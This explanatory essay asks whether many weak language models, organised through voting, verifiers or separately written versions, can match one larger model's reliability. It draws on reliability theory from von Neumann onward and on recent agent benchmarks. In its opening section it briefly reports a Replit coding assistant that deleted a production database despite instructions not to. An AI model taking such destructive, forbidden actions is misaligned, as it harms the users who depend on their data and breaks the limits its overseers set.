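# Can many weak AI models, well organised, be as reliable as one larger model?

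## Two ways to make an AI system more reliable

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. Developers now use such models to build agents, which are programs in which the model can also act, for instance by running code, changing a booking or paying out a refund, and receives the result before the next step. Companies use agents for real work, and the agents still make mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. It also cites a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI developer Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI.

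A developer who wants fewer mistakes can train a better model, or keep the same model and improve the system around it. The system can run the model several times on the same work, split the work among several copies, and check the results. Electrical engineers worked out the theory of this second approach in the 1950s, for circuits whose parts failed at random. How well it works for language models is an open question, and in particular whether many cheap models that each make mistakes fairly often can be as reliable as one larger model.

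### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, usually report it as average accuracy. Reliability is how dependably a system does a task correctly, across repeated attempts and small changes in conditions. Rabanser and colleagues draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts: consistency over repeated runs, robustness when wording or tools change, predictability of failures, and limits on the harm failures cause. They consider all four independent of capability, so a very capable system can still be erratic and a modest one dependable within a narrow range of work.

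Two measures make the difference concrete. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds; *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) applied it to programs that either pass their tests or fail them. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, added pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For a single task on which each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the formulas are short:

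pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model succeeds 90% of the time, the probability that five independent attempts all fail is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, so its pass@5 is 99.999%. The probability that all five succeed is 0.9^5, so its pass^5 is 59%. Pass@5 matters to a programmer with a good set of tests, who can discard the failures and keep one success, while pass^5 matters to an airline whose agent rebooks five passengers, because all five results take effect.

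The example has only one task, so it has only one success probability. A benchmark has many tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of completing each of ten tasks, while another always completes nine of them and never the tenth. Both average 90%, but the first scores 59% on pass^5 and 99.999% on pass@5, while the second scores 90% on both. Repeated attempts can therefore help only the first agent. For this reason, Yao and colleagues compute pass^k for each task before averaging. If c of n trials of a task succeed, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n.

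Real models lie between these extremes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models twenty times each on 507 office workflows, such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims, and checked the final state of the company's records after every run. Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-attempt success rate, 66.50%, and succeeded in all twenty runs on 47.53% of the workflows (its pass^20 score). If it had the same 66.5% chance of success on every workflow, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so its successes and failures must cluster on particular workflows. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a similar pattern in data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do and runs many of its tasks repeatedly. In 83% of these sets of runs, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

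Clustering does not remove the inconsistency. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in five tries, and only 12 of those passed every time. The gap is widest for cheaper models. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model by current standards, averaged 51.70% in the test by Li and colleagues. It passed 89.35% of tasks at least once in 20 runs (pass@20), but only 10.93% in all 20 (pass^20). A better arrangement could therefore make the small model more reliable, provided that something picks out the successful runs. Surface signs are not enough to identify them, because many failed runs in this test ended cleanly after actions that were valid in form.

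### Why long work is hard

Most useful work takes many steps, and errors accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability p and one failed step fails the whole task, a task of s steps succeeds with probability p^s. A model that is right 99% of the time per step completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 tries. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states this formally: with an error rate of ε per step, the probability of completing N steps without error is (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN).

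Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a task can be before the chance of success drops below a chosen level s. The answer is ln(s) / ln(p) steps. At a level of 50%, a model with 99% accuracy per step manages 69 steps and one with 99.9% manages 693. Cutting errors tenfold makes the achievable task about ten times longer, even though the two models score almost the same on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues use this to defend further spending on training, but a vote or a check that cut the error rate of each step tenfold would lengthen the task by the same factor.

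The formula assumes, as Sinha and colleagues state, that accuracy per step stays constant, errors are independent, and the model never repairs a mistake. In their own experiments, however, accuracy per step fell as the runs went on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared several curve shapes over 36 combinations of model and task. The constant-rate curve fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff curve, with strong models near perfect up to some critical length. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems right.

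Researchers disagree about whether agents fail at a steady rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task, so each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. In 2026 Ord withdrew this and concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao objects that the curve of success rate against task length cannot support that conclusion either. A pool of tasks contains easy and hard ones of every length, and an agent's successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. The average failure rate then seems to fall with length even if it is constant within each task.

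An older result also fits this picture. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the tasks that models complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time. With a single constant failure rate, they would be only about three times shorter. Zhao's own analysis of repeated runs of the same task suggests that the failure rate rises within a task for five leading models in METR's earlier data release. That interpretation needs assumptions the data cannot verify, and in the later release the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. It is safest to treat p^s as an order-of-magnitude guide rather than a forecast.

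### A better model or a better arrangement

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are set during a training run. Computers work through an enormous body of text, compare the model's prediction at each point with the text that follows, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the parameters are adjusted to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The developer pays for all this before the first customer uses the model, and every later use benefits from the improvement. Training-time scaling means training with more parameters, more data or more reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) projected that, if the trends of the time continued, some models would by the end of 2026 be trained with roughly 100 times as much compute, or calculation,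 as the largest models of 2023. Each further gain tends to need more compute than the last.

Inference-time compute is the computation a system uses on each task once its models are trained. It can go into one long chain of reasoning, many separate attempts, or several agents with different jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the practice as widespread among developers. Long reasoning blurs the line between the two routes, since models learn to use it well largely through reinforcement learning, which is training. The clearest case of the second route is therefore redundancy, in which several components do the same piece of work so that one error need not become the system's error. A component here is one model call or one agent inside a larger system, and it is weak if it costs less and errs more often than the best model available. Redundancy often comes together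 with decomposition, which splits a task into small subtasks for separate calls, and with a rule for combining answers, the simplest being a majority vote.

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a set of tests that runs a program, a proof checker that goes through a mathematical argument line by line, or another language model that reads the work. If the verifier never errs, a system can make k attempts, keep one that the verifier accepts, and achieve a success rate equal to pass@k. Without a verifier, the system must pick an answer blindly or vote. Yao and colleagues likewise consider pass@k suited to tasks with good tests, and pass^k suited to customer service, where consistency matters. If a verifier rejects a correct answer, the system wastes an attempt, but if it accepts a wrong one, the system returns that answer as its final result. Making more attempts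 does not reliably prevent this, because it also gives the verifier more wrong answers to accept.

### What the claim says, and what would test it

The claim that organisation can replace larger models has strong, moderate and weak forms, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

The strong form of the claim is that redundancy can replace further training. Developers could stop improving the underlying model, at least for the sake of reliability, and make systems more reliable by organising models better. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent statement of this claim. It proposes voting on tiny subtasks as a path forward "instead of relying on continual improvement of current LLMs". This strong form would be much harder to defend if, on some important kind of work, no affordable number of weak models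 could match the larger one.

The moderate form of the claim is that redundancy is cheaper for some tasks. A few good examples are enough to establish this, so the more interesting question is which tasks these are and how common they are in real work. The weak form is that redundancy adds to what training achieves but replaces none of it. A good arrangement improves any model, and a better model still does better in the same arrangement. This claim is easy to defend because it is compatible with almost any result, but for the same reason it is of little use to someone deciding where to spend money.

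A group of weak models should count as a substitute for a larger model only if it achieves the same reliability on the same task at equal or lower total cost. Each condition rules out a common shortcut. Same reliability means the same error rate over repeated runs, so it is not enough to match the larger model on average accuracy, or on pass@k without a way to choose among the attempts. Same task means that both sides get the same help. If the weak models receive a ready-made plan or a set of tests and the larger model does not, the comparison measures the effect of that help. For the weak models, total cost includes discarded attempts, calls to the verifier and the human work of dividing the task into pieces. For the larger model, it includes training, which a buyer normally pays for through the price of each call.

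Sinha and colleagues ran a small comparison in which models had to keep a running sum up to date, with all the numbers supplied. They had a model with 12 billion parameters answer several times at each turn and took the majority answer, using as much text in total as the same model would have used to reason step by step. Voting helped only marginally, and matched neither step-by-step reasoning nor a larger model that answered directly. Redundancy can therefore fall short of both alternatives even on work that looks ideally simple. But one artificial task with models from 2025 cannot support a general conclusion, and Sinha and colleagues note that voting has been highly competitive on mathematics and common-sense questions.

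Three conditions explain much of the variation between cases. The components must be right more often than they are wrong, or a majority vote will confirm the error. Their errors must not coincide, because if five copies all give the same wrong answer, voting cannot correct it. The clustered failures of Claude Opus 5 suggest that repeated runs of a single model often don't meet this condition. Where a checker selects the answer, it must be better at judging the work than the worker is at doing it. Even a model checking its own work may not meet this condition. When Sinha and colleagues told reasoning models to re-verify their running totals, the models frequently failed to verify them correctly, sometimes because they made new arithmetic mistakes.

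## Reliable circuits from unreliable parts

The rule that a majority vote needs voters who are right more often than wrong comes from the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that a group chooses between two options, one of them correct, that every member picks the correct one with the same probability p, and that the members' mistakes are independent. If p is above one half, the majority of an odd-numbered group is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With p at 60%, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) includes a short proof that such a majority is never less accurate than one of its members.

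The effect reverses when each voter is right less than half the time. If 101 people choose between two options and each is right 40% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Adding voters makes such a group worse. A group can more easily be right when a question has many possible answers, because the wrong votes may be spread among them. The correct answer then only needs more votes than any single wrong one.

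### Three components and a voter

Suppose three components do the same calculation, each errs with probability e, and a perfect voter passes on the majority result. The system fails if exactly two components err, which can happen in three ways with probability e²(1 − e) each, or if all three do, with probability e³:

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

For e = 1% the result is 0.000298, or about 0.03%, so tripling the equipment cuts the error rate by a factor of 34. Voting helps good components far more than poor ones, because the error rate after the vote depends mainly on the square of e. At e = 0.1% the same vote cuts errors by a factor of more than 300, but at e = 40% it only reduces them to 35.2%.

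A real voter is a piece of equipment too, and it can fail. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures that appeared in print in 1956, worked out what follows. If the voter reports the opposite of the majority with probability ε, the system errs when the majority is wrong and the voter works, or when the majority is right and the voter fails. Together these give

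ε + (1 − 2ε)(3e² − 2e³)

If the voter and each component err 1% of the time, the system errs 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than one component alone. Even with perfect components, the system would still err 1% of the time because of the voter. Adding a second voter after the first doesn't remove this limit, because nothing corrects the last voter's errors.

Von Neumann had a further reason to want votes inside a machine, which was to stop errors from building up. He considered a memory element that repeats a stored yes or no at every cycle and flips it by mistake with probability ε. After s cycles, its advantage over a coin toss has shrunk by a factor of (1 − 2ε)^s. At ε = 1% and 100 cycles, the stored value is right only 57% of the time. Now let three copies of the signal pass through a noisy vote at each stage instead. The error no longer drifts towards 50% but settles at

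½ (1 − √((1 − 6ε) / (1 − 2ε)))

which is 1.03% for ε = 1%, however many stages follow. The square root exists only if ε is below one sixth. At or above that value, each vote adds more error than it removes, and the signal decays into a coin toss after all.

Holding a value steady is easier than computing with it. In a vote, all three inputs should agree, so a single wrong one is outvoted. In a computing step, the inputs may rightly differ, so a single wrong one can make the output wrong. If each input is wrong with probability e and the component itself fails with probability ε, the chance of a wrong output can be as high as ε + 3e. Von Neumann therefore put a vote after each computing step, and proved that the error stays bounded if components fail less than 0.73% of the time. But his construction triples the number of components for each further step. A calculation 160 steps deep would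 need about 2 × 10^76 components, which he estimated to be somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

### Bundles of wires

His second design, which he called multiplexing, grows much more slowly. It replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same signal. The bundle counts as a yes if at least 93% of its wires are on, and as a no if at most 7% are. Anything in between is a malfunction. No single component can spoil a result, so the floor disappears, but it returns if one unreliable component has to read the final bundle and act on it.

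N copies likewise replace each component, and each copy takes one wire from each incoming bundle. The copies do the computing, but they can also spread errors. Von Neumann's example is a majority component with three incoming bundles of five wires. Two bundles stand for yes, each with four wires on, and the third stands for no, with none on. The output should be yes, but only three of its five wires might be on, because the two faulty wires can go to different copies and make both output no. The share of wrong wires would then double, from one fifth in each yes bundle to two fifths in the output.

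A restoring stage then reduces the share of wrong wires in the bundle. It splits every wire into three, shuffles the copies, and feeds them in groups of three into N majority components. If a share α of the incoming wires is wrong, about 3α² − 2α³ of the outgoing wires are wrong, the same formula as for three components and a perfect voter. One pass reduces the share of wrong wires from 10% to 2.8%, and a second reduces it to 0.2%, not counting new errors that the restoring components add. Computing and restoring stages alternate through the whole machine.

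The shuffle is essential because without it, the three inputs to a vote could be branches of the same wire, which would all carry the same error. Von Neumann also warned about circuits with feedback, where a signal returns to the component it came from. An error there can persist indefinitely.

For his numerical results, von Neumann used a different component, now known as a NAND gate, which outputs no only when both its inputs are yes. Any logic circuit can be built from NAND gates alone. If each gate fails once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in just under 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in about three out of ten billion. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for an average of eight hours between errors. His design uses three gates per wire, so the 2,500 tubes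 would become more than 100 million, and he judged the method impractical for the technology of the time. Yet 25% more wires would have made the machine 1,600 times more reliable, because redundancy takes many wires to start working well but relatively few more to improve reliability greatly after that.

### How bad the components may be

Von Neumann put the limit for this design at a component error of 1.07%. Above that, adding more wires to the bundles cannot bring the risk of malfunction below a fixed level. His equations confirm this figure. Suppose two bundles, each with 93% of its wires on, enter a NAND stage followed by restoration. The output should be a "no", which means that at most 7% of its wires are on. At a component error of 1.07%, an average of 6.98% are on, but at 1.08% the average exceeds 7%.

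This limit belongs to one design, and others tolerate more. Mathematicians later found exact limits for formulas, which are circuits where each component's output feeds only one other component. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that one sixth, or 16.7%, is the limit for components with three inputs, even if they are free to do something other than vote. Evans and Schulman extended the result to any odd number of inputs k:

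limit = 1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k × C(k−1, (k−1)/2))

Here C(n, m) is again the number of ways to pick m items out of n. The formula gives a limit of one sixth (about 16.7%) for three inputs and 23.3% for five, so a reliable circuit can tolerate more frequent errors from components that combine more signals. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) completed the proof that the limit for components with two inputs is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%.

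These limits guarantee less than they seem to, because "reliable" in this literature means only that the output is right more often than wrong by some fixed margin. With three-input votes and a component error of 16%, just under the limit, a long chain of votes settles at an error of 38%, which is not reliable in the ordinary sense. Hajek and Weller's proof that reliable computation is possible with component errors up to one sixth also assumes that every component fails at exactly the same known rate. If components may also fail less often than that, the guaranteed limit lies somewhere between 8.4% and 16.7%.

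All of these results assume independent errors. Von Neumann called a constant error rate "an unrealistic assumption", since a component's error rate may depend on its inputs, change over time, or differ from that of its neighbours. He thought it much more realistic to assume that failures can depend on one another and on the state of the machine, but he did not attempt to calculate that case.

### Relays in series and in parallel

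A relay is a switch that opens or closes when a current flows through its coil. It can fail to close when it should, or close when it should not. In *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, Moore and Shannon (1956) assigned probabilities to these failures and studied how to connect many unreliable relays into a more reliable circuit.

A network of four relays is enough to show the principle. If each is closed with probability p, two of them in series conduct only when both are closed, with probability p². Now connect two such pairs side by side, so that current can flow through either. The whole network conducts with probability

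h(p) = 1 − (1 − p²)² = 2p² − p⁴

If each relay closes 90% of the time when it should and 10% of the time when it should not, the four-relay network conducts 96.4% and 2.0% of the time respectively. Replacing each relay with a copy of the network gives 16 relays and improves these figures to 99.5% and 0.08%. The network needs no separate voter because the wiring combines the signals, although the wiring must be sound. The threshold is 61.8%. The network reduces both kinds of error only if each relay closes more often than that when it should and less often than that when it should not. Von Neumann found the same input-output curve for restoring stages made of NAND gates.

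Engineers differed on what redundancy was for. *On the Construction of Minimally Redundant Reliable System Designs* (1961), from Bell Laboratories, presents it as an alternative to improving every part of a machine when that would cost too much. Lyons (1962), in IBM's research journal, proposed it "not as a replacement, but rather as a supplement" to the most reliable components available and the simplest possible design. The strong and weak forms of the claim about language models differ in much the same way.

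### Two reviewers

The economists Sah and Stiglitz applied this arithmetic to people in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). In what they call a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if two reviewers both approve it. If each approves with probability p, this happens with probability p², as with two relays in series. In a polyarchy, the second reviewer looks at whatever the first has rejected, and either can approve it, so the probability is p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p), as with two relays in parallel. The table shows the results when each reviewer accepts 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, and all judge independently.

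| Rule | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 10% |
| Both of two must approve | 81% | 1% |
| Either of two may approve | 99% | 19% |
| Two of three must approve | 97.2% | 2.8% |

With only two reviewers, a lower rate of one error means a higher rate of the other. *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, also by Sah and Stiglitz, states the general result that, if reviewers are equally good in both systems, polyarchies accept more of the bad projects and hierarchies reject more of the good ones. Which system is better depends on the mix of proposals. If ten of 100 proposals are good, the hierarchy accepts on average 8.1 good ones and 0.9 bad ones. The polyarchy accepts 9.9 good ones and 17.1 bad ones, so most of what it approves is bad. With these acceptance rates, the hierarchy does better whenever all the bad proposals together would lose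 more than all the good ones would earn.

A three-member committee that decides by majority reduces both errors but needs more reviews. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) takes these extra reviews into account to calculate the best size for each form of organisation and how many members of a committee should have to agree.

### Coding theory for networks of agents

In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) apply this kind of mathematics to AI agents. They study tasks that consist of many linked claims, each true or false, such as "this step of the proof is valid". Some agents judge single claims, and others check whether a small group of claims is consistent. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik note that if independent agents all answered the same question instead, a majority vote would be enough and it would hardly matter which agents communicate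 with each other.

Their model comes from low-density parity-check codes, which protect data against loss in transmission. The sender arranges the bits, the zeros and ones of the message, so that each of many small groups contains an even number of ones. If only one bit in a group is missing, the receiver can work it out from the others, and the recovered bit may then help the receiver work out a missing bit in another group.

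Checks on agents' work are less symmetrical. If a check on a group of steps passes, every step in the group is valid, but a failed check locates the error only if all the other steps are already known to be valid. In the paper's example, a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even contains an arithmetic slip in step 3. The agents assigned to steps 1 and 2 confirm them, while those assigned to steps 3 and 4 give no verdict. A check of steps 1 and 4 passes, so step 4 is valid. A check of steps 1 to 3 fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are known to be valid, the mistake must be in step 3. If the agent for step 2 had also given no verdict, the failed check could not have located the error.

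Density evolution is a method for predicting what share of claims will remain unresolved in a very large network. The classical version uses parity checks that always work. Suppose a share ε of claims starts out unresolved, each claim belongs to c checks, and each check covers d claims. Let x be the chance that a claim is still unresolved when one of its checks needs it. That happens only if the claim started unresolved and none of its other c − 1 checks has settled it, and each of those needs to know its other d − 1 claims. One round therefore changes x to

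ε × [1 − (1 − x)^(d−1)]^(c−1)

With three checks per claim and six claims per check, a network that starts with 40% of claims unresolved eventually resolves almost all of them. One that starts with 45% unresolved stops with nearly a third still unresolved. The boundary is near 43%, so a small change in the agents can decide whether the network succeeds, as it can near von Neumann's threshold. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik extend the method to checks like those in the proof, and to three separate failures: an agent gives no verdict, a check returns no result, or a message is lost. They prove that these failures do not reduce to a single noise level, so a developer has to consider separately how much improving each one would help.

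The theory assumes that agents and checks may stay silent but never certify anything false. Von Neumann's components could send wrong signals, which is a harder problem. A proof checker comes close to meeting the assumption. A set of tests may not, because a faulty program can pass every one. The paper deals with this by defining a claim as correct if the checker's own standard accepts it, so its predictions for software cover only whether code will pass the tests. Language models used as checkers fall further short of the assumption. The reasoning models that rechecked their own sums, for example, made new mistakes while doing so. A single false pass can do a lot of damage. If the check of steps 1 to 3 had wrongly passed, it would have certified the faulty step along with the two sound ones, and the rules provide no way to withdraw a certificate.

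Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik also assume that the network contains few short loops and that failures are independent. Having few short loops means that the evidence reaching a check comes from nearly separate sources. A task in which many parts depend on one central piece violates this first assumption. Two agents that run on the same underlying model may well fail on the same claim, and the theory does not cover that case.

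## Separately written programs that fail on the same inputs

Running three copies of a program gives no protection against its bugs, because all three make the same mistake on the same input. In the 1970s, software engineers proposed N-version programming to address this. N teams separately write the program from one specification, and the system runs every version on each input and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, the vote arithmetic for circuits also applies to them, and each version can be less reliable than a program that has to work alone. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a suggestion that companies could even get the versions by mail order from hobbyists. The current argument for using many cheap language models is much the same.

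### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers had already put pairs of separately written programs into the flap controls of an Airbus and into Swedish railway signals, but nobody had rigorously tested whether such programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a trusted reference program.

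On average, the programs failed only about 700 times per million tests. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such tests. The difference was 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

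The students made similar mistakes without copying from each other, and the joint failures included programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the comparison. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student checked only whether the angle at the chosen point was zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of the faults in the experiment involved two or more programs.

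Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covers only one small program, and in it they say they do not know whether the result extends to others. They advised against relying on the method where lives are at stake until more evidence was available, but they did not conclude that it never works.

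### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programmers who never meet can still fail together. They imagine a large population of programmers who might write the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of them whose program would fail on x, which *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes as the difficulty of the input. If a project picks two programmers at random, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of this square over all inputs, which equals

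(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is zero if all inputs are equally difficult and positive otherwise. So when difficulty varies, the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers share nothing except the problem.

Programs can fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose one input in 100 is hard enough that half of all programmers get it wrong, and nobody fails on the other 99. The average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times as often. The radar experiment shows a similar pattern. Two of its 27 programs, picked at random, both fail on about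 13 tests per million. The square of the average failure rate accounts for only half a test per million, and the variance in difficulty between inputs accounts for nearly all the rest.

### Several versions can still beat one

Correlated failures reduce the benefit of voting, but they need not remove it. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the failure rate of an N-version system is the chance that a majority fails on an input, averaged over all inputs. Condorcet's rule then applies to each input separately, so voting lowers the failure rate on inputs where fewer than half of programmers would fail and raises it where more than half would. In the example with one hard input in 100, exactly half fail on it, so a vote of three, or of any larger odd number, fails as often as a single program. If 60% failed on that input, a vote would fail more often than a single program.

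In the radar experiment, at most eight of the 27 programs failed on any one test, so a vote among all 27 would have been right on all million tests. The counts of joint failures show that if three of the programs are picked at random, two or more of them fail on about 37 tests per million. If the programs failed independently, that figure would be about one. A vote of three therefore fails more than 30 times as often as independence would predict, but only one-nineteenth as often as the average single program.

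This is a defence of the method, but it compares the vote with an average program. Six of the 27 programs had no failures, and a project that could identify one of those would not need the others. Better working methods can also reduce joint failures. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment by Cai and colleagues in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner procedure led to far fewer of them.

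### Programs written by language models

N-version programming has stayed rare as much because of cost as because of correlated failure, since few projects can pay for the same software three times. A language model can write dozens of versions for very little. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested again whether separately written programs fail independently, using twelve models and 224 problems from programming contests. For each problem, each model wrote five programs for every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles, which makes 900 programs per problem across the twelve models. The models ranged from small ones with seven billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS, an open model with 120 billion parameters, but did not include the largest models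 of the time.

Nogueira and colleagues first discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, much as the students' programs had to pass an acceptance test. They then compared the remaining programs' failures pair by pair, measuring by how many standard deviations the overlap exceeded the average expected by chance. For example, if one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five, chance alone gives an average overlap of two. The average score on the ordinary tests was 2.04, which is a strong overlap because the highest possible score with ten tests is 3, for two programs that fail on exactly the same ones. The average rose to 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, but part of the rise is because there were more of these tests and the maximum score grows with their number.

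The calculation treats all tests of one kind as equally difficult, so a test that is hard for every model adds to the measured overlap, as the variance of θ does in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. It makes no difference to a voting system whether two programs fail together because they share a flaw or because the input is hard.

### How much of the possible gain voting achieved

In the voting part of the study, a group of three or five programs passes a test if most of its members pass it, and counts as correct only if it passes every test for the problem. Single programs had an average reliability of 0.88, while groups of three reached 0.90 and groups of five reached 0.91.

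Nogueira and colleagues compare these gains with what voting could have added if the programs had failed independently. From the share of tests that each program in a group fails, they calculate the chance that a majority would pass one test under independence, then raise it to the power of the number of tests to get the reliability the group would have. Subtracting the average reliability of the group's members gives the largest gain that voting could have added. Their measure, redundancy effectiveness, is the sum of the actual gains over many groups divided by the sum of these possible gains.

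Suppose three programs each fail one of 30 tests, so none is correct alone. A majority vote passes every test unless two or more of the programs fail the same one. If their failures were independent, the vote would pass any one test with a probability of 99.67%, and all 30 with a probability of about 91%. On average, about 9.1 of every ten such groups would then pass all 30 tests. If only four do, the effectiveness is 4 / 9.1, or 0.44.

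The study reports the same figure for votes of five, and 0.43 for votes of three. A gain of 0.03 at an effectiveness of 0.44 implies that reliability would have reached roughly 0.95 if the programs had failed independently. The absolute levels deserve some caution, because only about 68% of the programs that survived the filter passed every test, which is hard to reconcile with a reliability of 0.88 for single programs. Nogueira and colleagues also left out problems that were too easy or too hard for earlier model-written programs, so 0.88 is not a typical success rate for contest problems.

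### Mixing models

When all the versions came from one model, effectiveness fell to 0.27 for votes of three and 0.24 for votes of five. When they came from at least two models, it was 0.44 for both. For all twelve models, adding versions from a different model helped more than adding versions from the same one. Mixing programming languages helped less, raising effectiveness from 0.37 to 0.44, and varying the prompt hardly mattered, even though one of the prompts asked for unconventional solutions. Developers who want independent votes therefore gain much more from using a second model than from rewording the question.

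Littlewood and Miller's extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model, described by Almeida and colleagues, offers a theoretical reason for this. In the extension, the two versions come from different populations of programmers. The variance in the formula is replaced by the covariance of the two populations' difficulties, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for one population are also hard for the other. This covariance can be small or even negative, and when it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than independence predicts. In practice, the AI models had too much in common for that to happen. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs by hand and found that failures that looked different often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 patterns of failure, and most of them came from the same mistaken shortcut.

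Pairs of weak models did worst. Their failures overlapped more than those of other pairs, they gained less from voting, and they remained unreliable. For groups drawn from Ministral-3 and the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder, a vote of five had negative effectiveness, meaning it made the results worse, as one would expect on inputs where most of the versions fail. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. No mixture beat the best single model. This counts against the strong claim about weak models, at least for votes of up to five on this kind of task. Nogueira and colleagues advise developers to test the strongest single model before they build a voting system.

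### Do stronger models fail more alike?

In the study of contest problems, the stronger a model was, the less its failures overlapped with those of other models. If models instead became more alike as they improved, mixing them would help less. The pair with the least overlap, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved an effectiveness of 0.69 in votes of five. One reason for the pattern seems to be that weak models share simple mistakes that strong ones avoid. On one problem, 254 programs ran out of time because they used a slow method. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none. But programs written by the same strong model still failed on much the same inputs.

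This result may not hold for the largest models, which the study did not test. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and once the models stop making simple mistakes, their remaining failures could be on problems that are hard for all of the models. Contest problems also have exact specifications and one correct behaviour. Nogueira and colleagues consider them a best case for independent failures, because real software has ambiguous requirements that several models might misread in the same way.

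Almeida and colleagues report more favourable results. On three small mathematical problems, they compared programs from 14 models with human-written programs from an online programming site, most of which date from before language models were common. Their system has two programs and fails only if both fail on the same input. They found that pairing model-written programs can make failures rarer, especially when the two programs come from different groups, such as different programming languages. The gain depended on the problem, the language and the settings used to generate the programs. They conclude that the old problem of correlated failures remains with language models, but that the models are a cheap new source of varied programs. Unlike a vote, a two-program system also needs some way to tell which answer is right when the two conflict.

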